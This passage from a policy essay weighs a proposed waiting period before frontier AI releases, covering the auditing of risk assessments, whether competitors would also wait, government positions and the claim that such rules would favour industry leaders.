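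On the day of the listing, more than 100 protesters outside Anthropic's headquarters called for a ban on recursive self-improvement, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. A voluntary wait was unlikely to satisfy them, since the company can shorten or end it whenever it likes.

Independent auditors would help, and Amodei's proposed law includes them. But thezvi asks who would audit the risk assessments and decide whether they were good enough. He fears that a company could technically comply with a report that revealed little. He says Anthropic has already written one safety framework to comply with a California law and kept a separate one as its real policy. A waiting period is easier to audit than a risk assessment, because the auditor only has to establish whether a model ran a certain job on a certain date. Whether a safety case is convincing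 will remain a matter of judgment, so it matters more that the person judging it doesn't work for the company.

### Would competitors wait too?

According to Amodei, leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Six weeks is therefore a substantial part of a typical lead. In the example above, a 90-day wait adds 45 days to each generation if the previous model works half as fast. A company with a three-month lead would then lose it after two generations if its rivals didn't wait.

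Rivals have praised the idea more readily than they have followed it. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, all supported Amodei's first essay. Yet Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) points out that Google released four frontier models between mid-October and November 18. These quick releases show that Anthropic can't count on others to slow down with it, though they don't prove that Google neglects safety.

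Governments could require everyone to wait. Amodei acknowledges that some agreements between companies would need government support to be legal. President Trump rejected the slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins." China's state-run Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and protect American dominance. The Democrats' victories in the November midterm elections made an American law more likely, but Trump could still oppose it.

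The competitive objection is strong against long, unilateral pauses and weaker against short ones. A company with a lead of several months can give up a few weeks and still be ahead, and it may learn from the pause how to make a later law workable. The objection is also weaker against a law that covers all American developers, because they would keep their positions relative to each other. Their lead over China would still shrink, so lawmakers would have to decide how much of it to give up for safety.

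### Do such rules favor the leaders?

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video startup Argil, calls Amodei's plan a very dangerous idea. He argues that companies with large legal teams would help write the rules and then use them to keep newcomers out. He also criticizes Amodei for discussing at length how to align AI without addressing how to align the officials who could shut it down.

The charge is more convincing for rules that require audits, risk assessments or resident evaluators, which cost roughly the same for small and large developers and so take a bigger share of a small company's budget. A limit on capability has the opposite effect at first, because OpenAI would have to stop at the agreed level while a company two years behind could continue until it caught up. A waiting period that applied only to models that advance the frontier would also not affect most startups, including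 one that makes videos with existing technology.

The leaders could still gain an advantage by designing the tests. If every developer had to measure perplexity on OpenAI's internal code, OpenAI would know the material best. An independent body could reduce this problem by keeping its own secret test data and publishing how it sets the thresholds. Le Pogam's worry about officials would remain, because a body that can stop a company's training can also use that power to favor a competitor. Lawmakers could limit the danger by requiring written reasons, giving companies a right of appeal, and having each stop order expire unless the regulator renews it.
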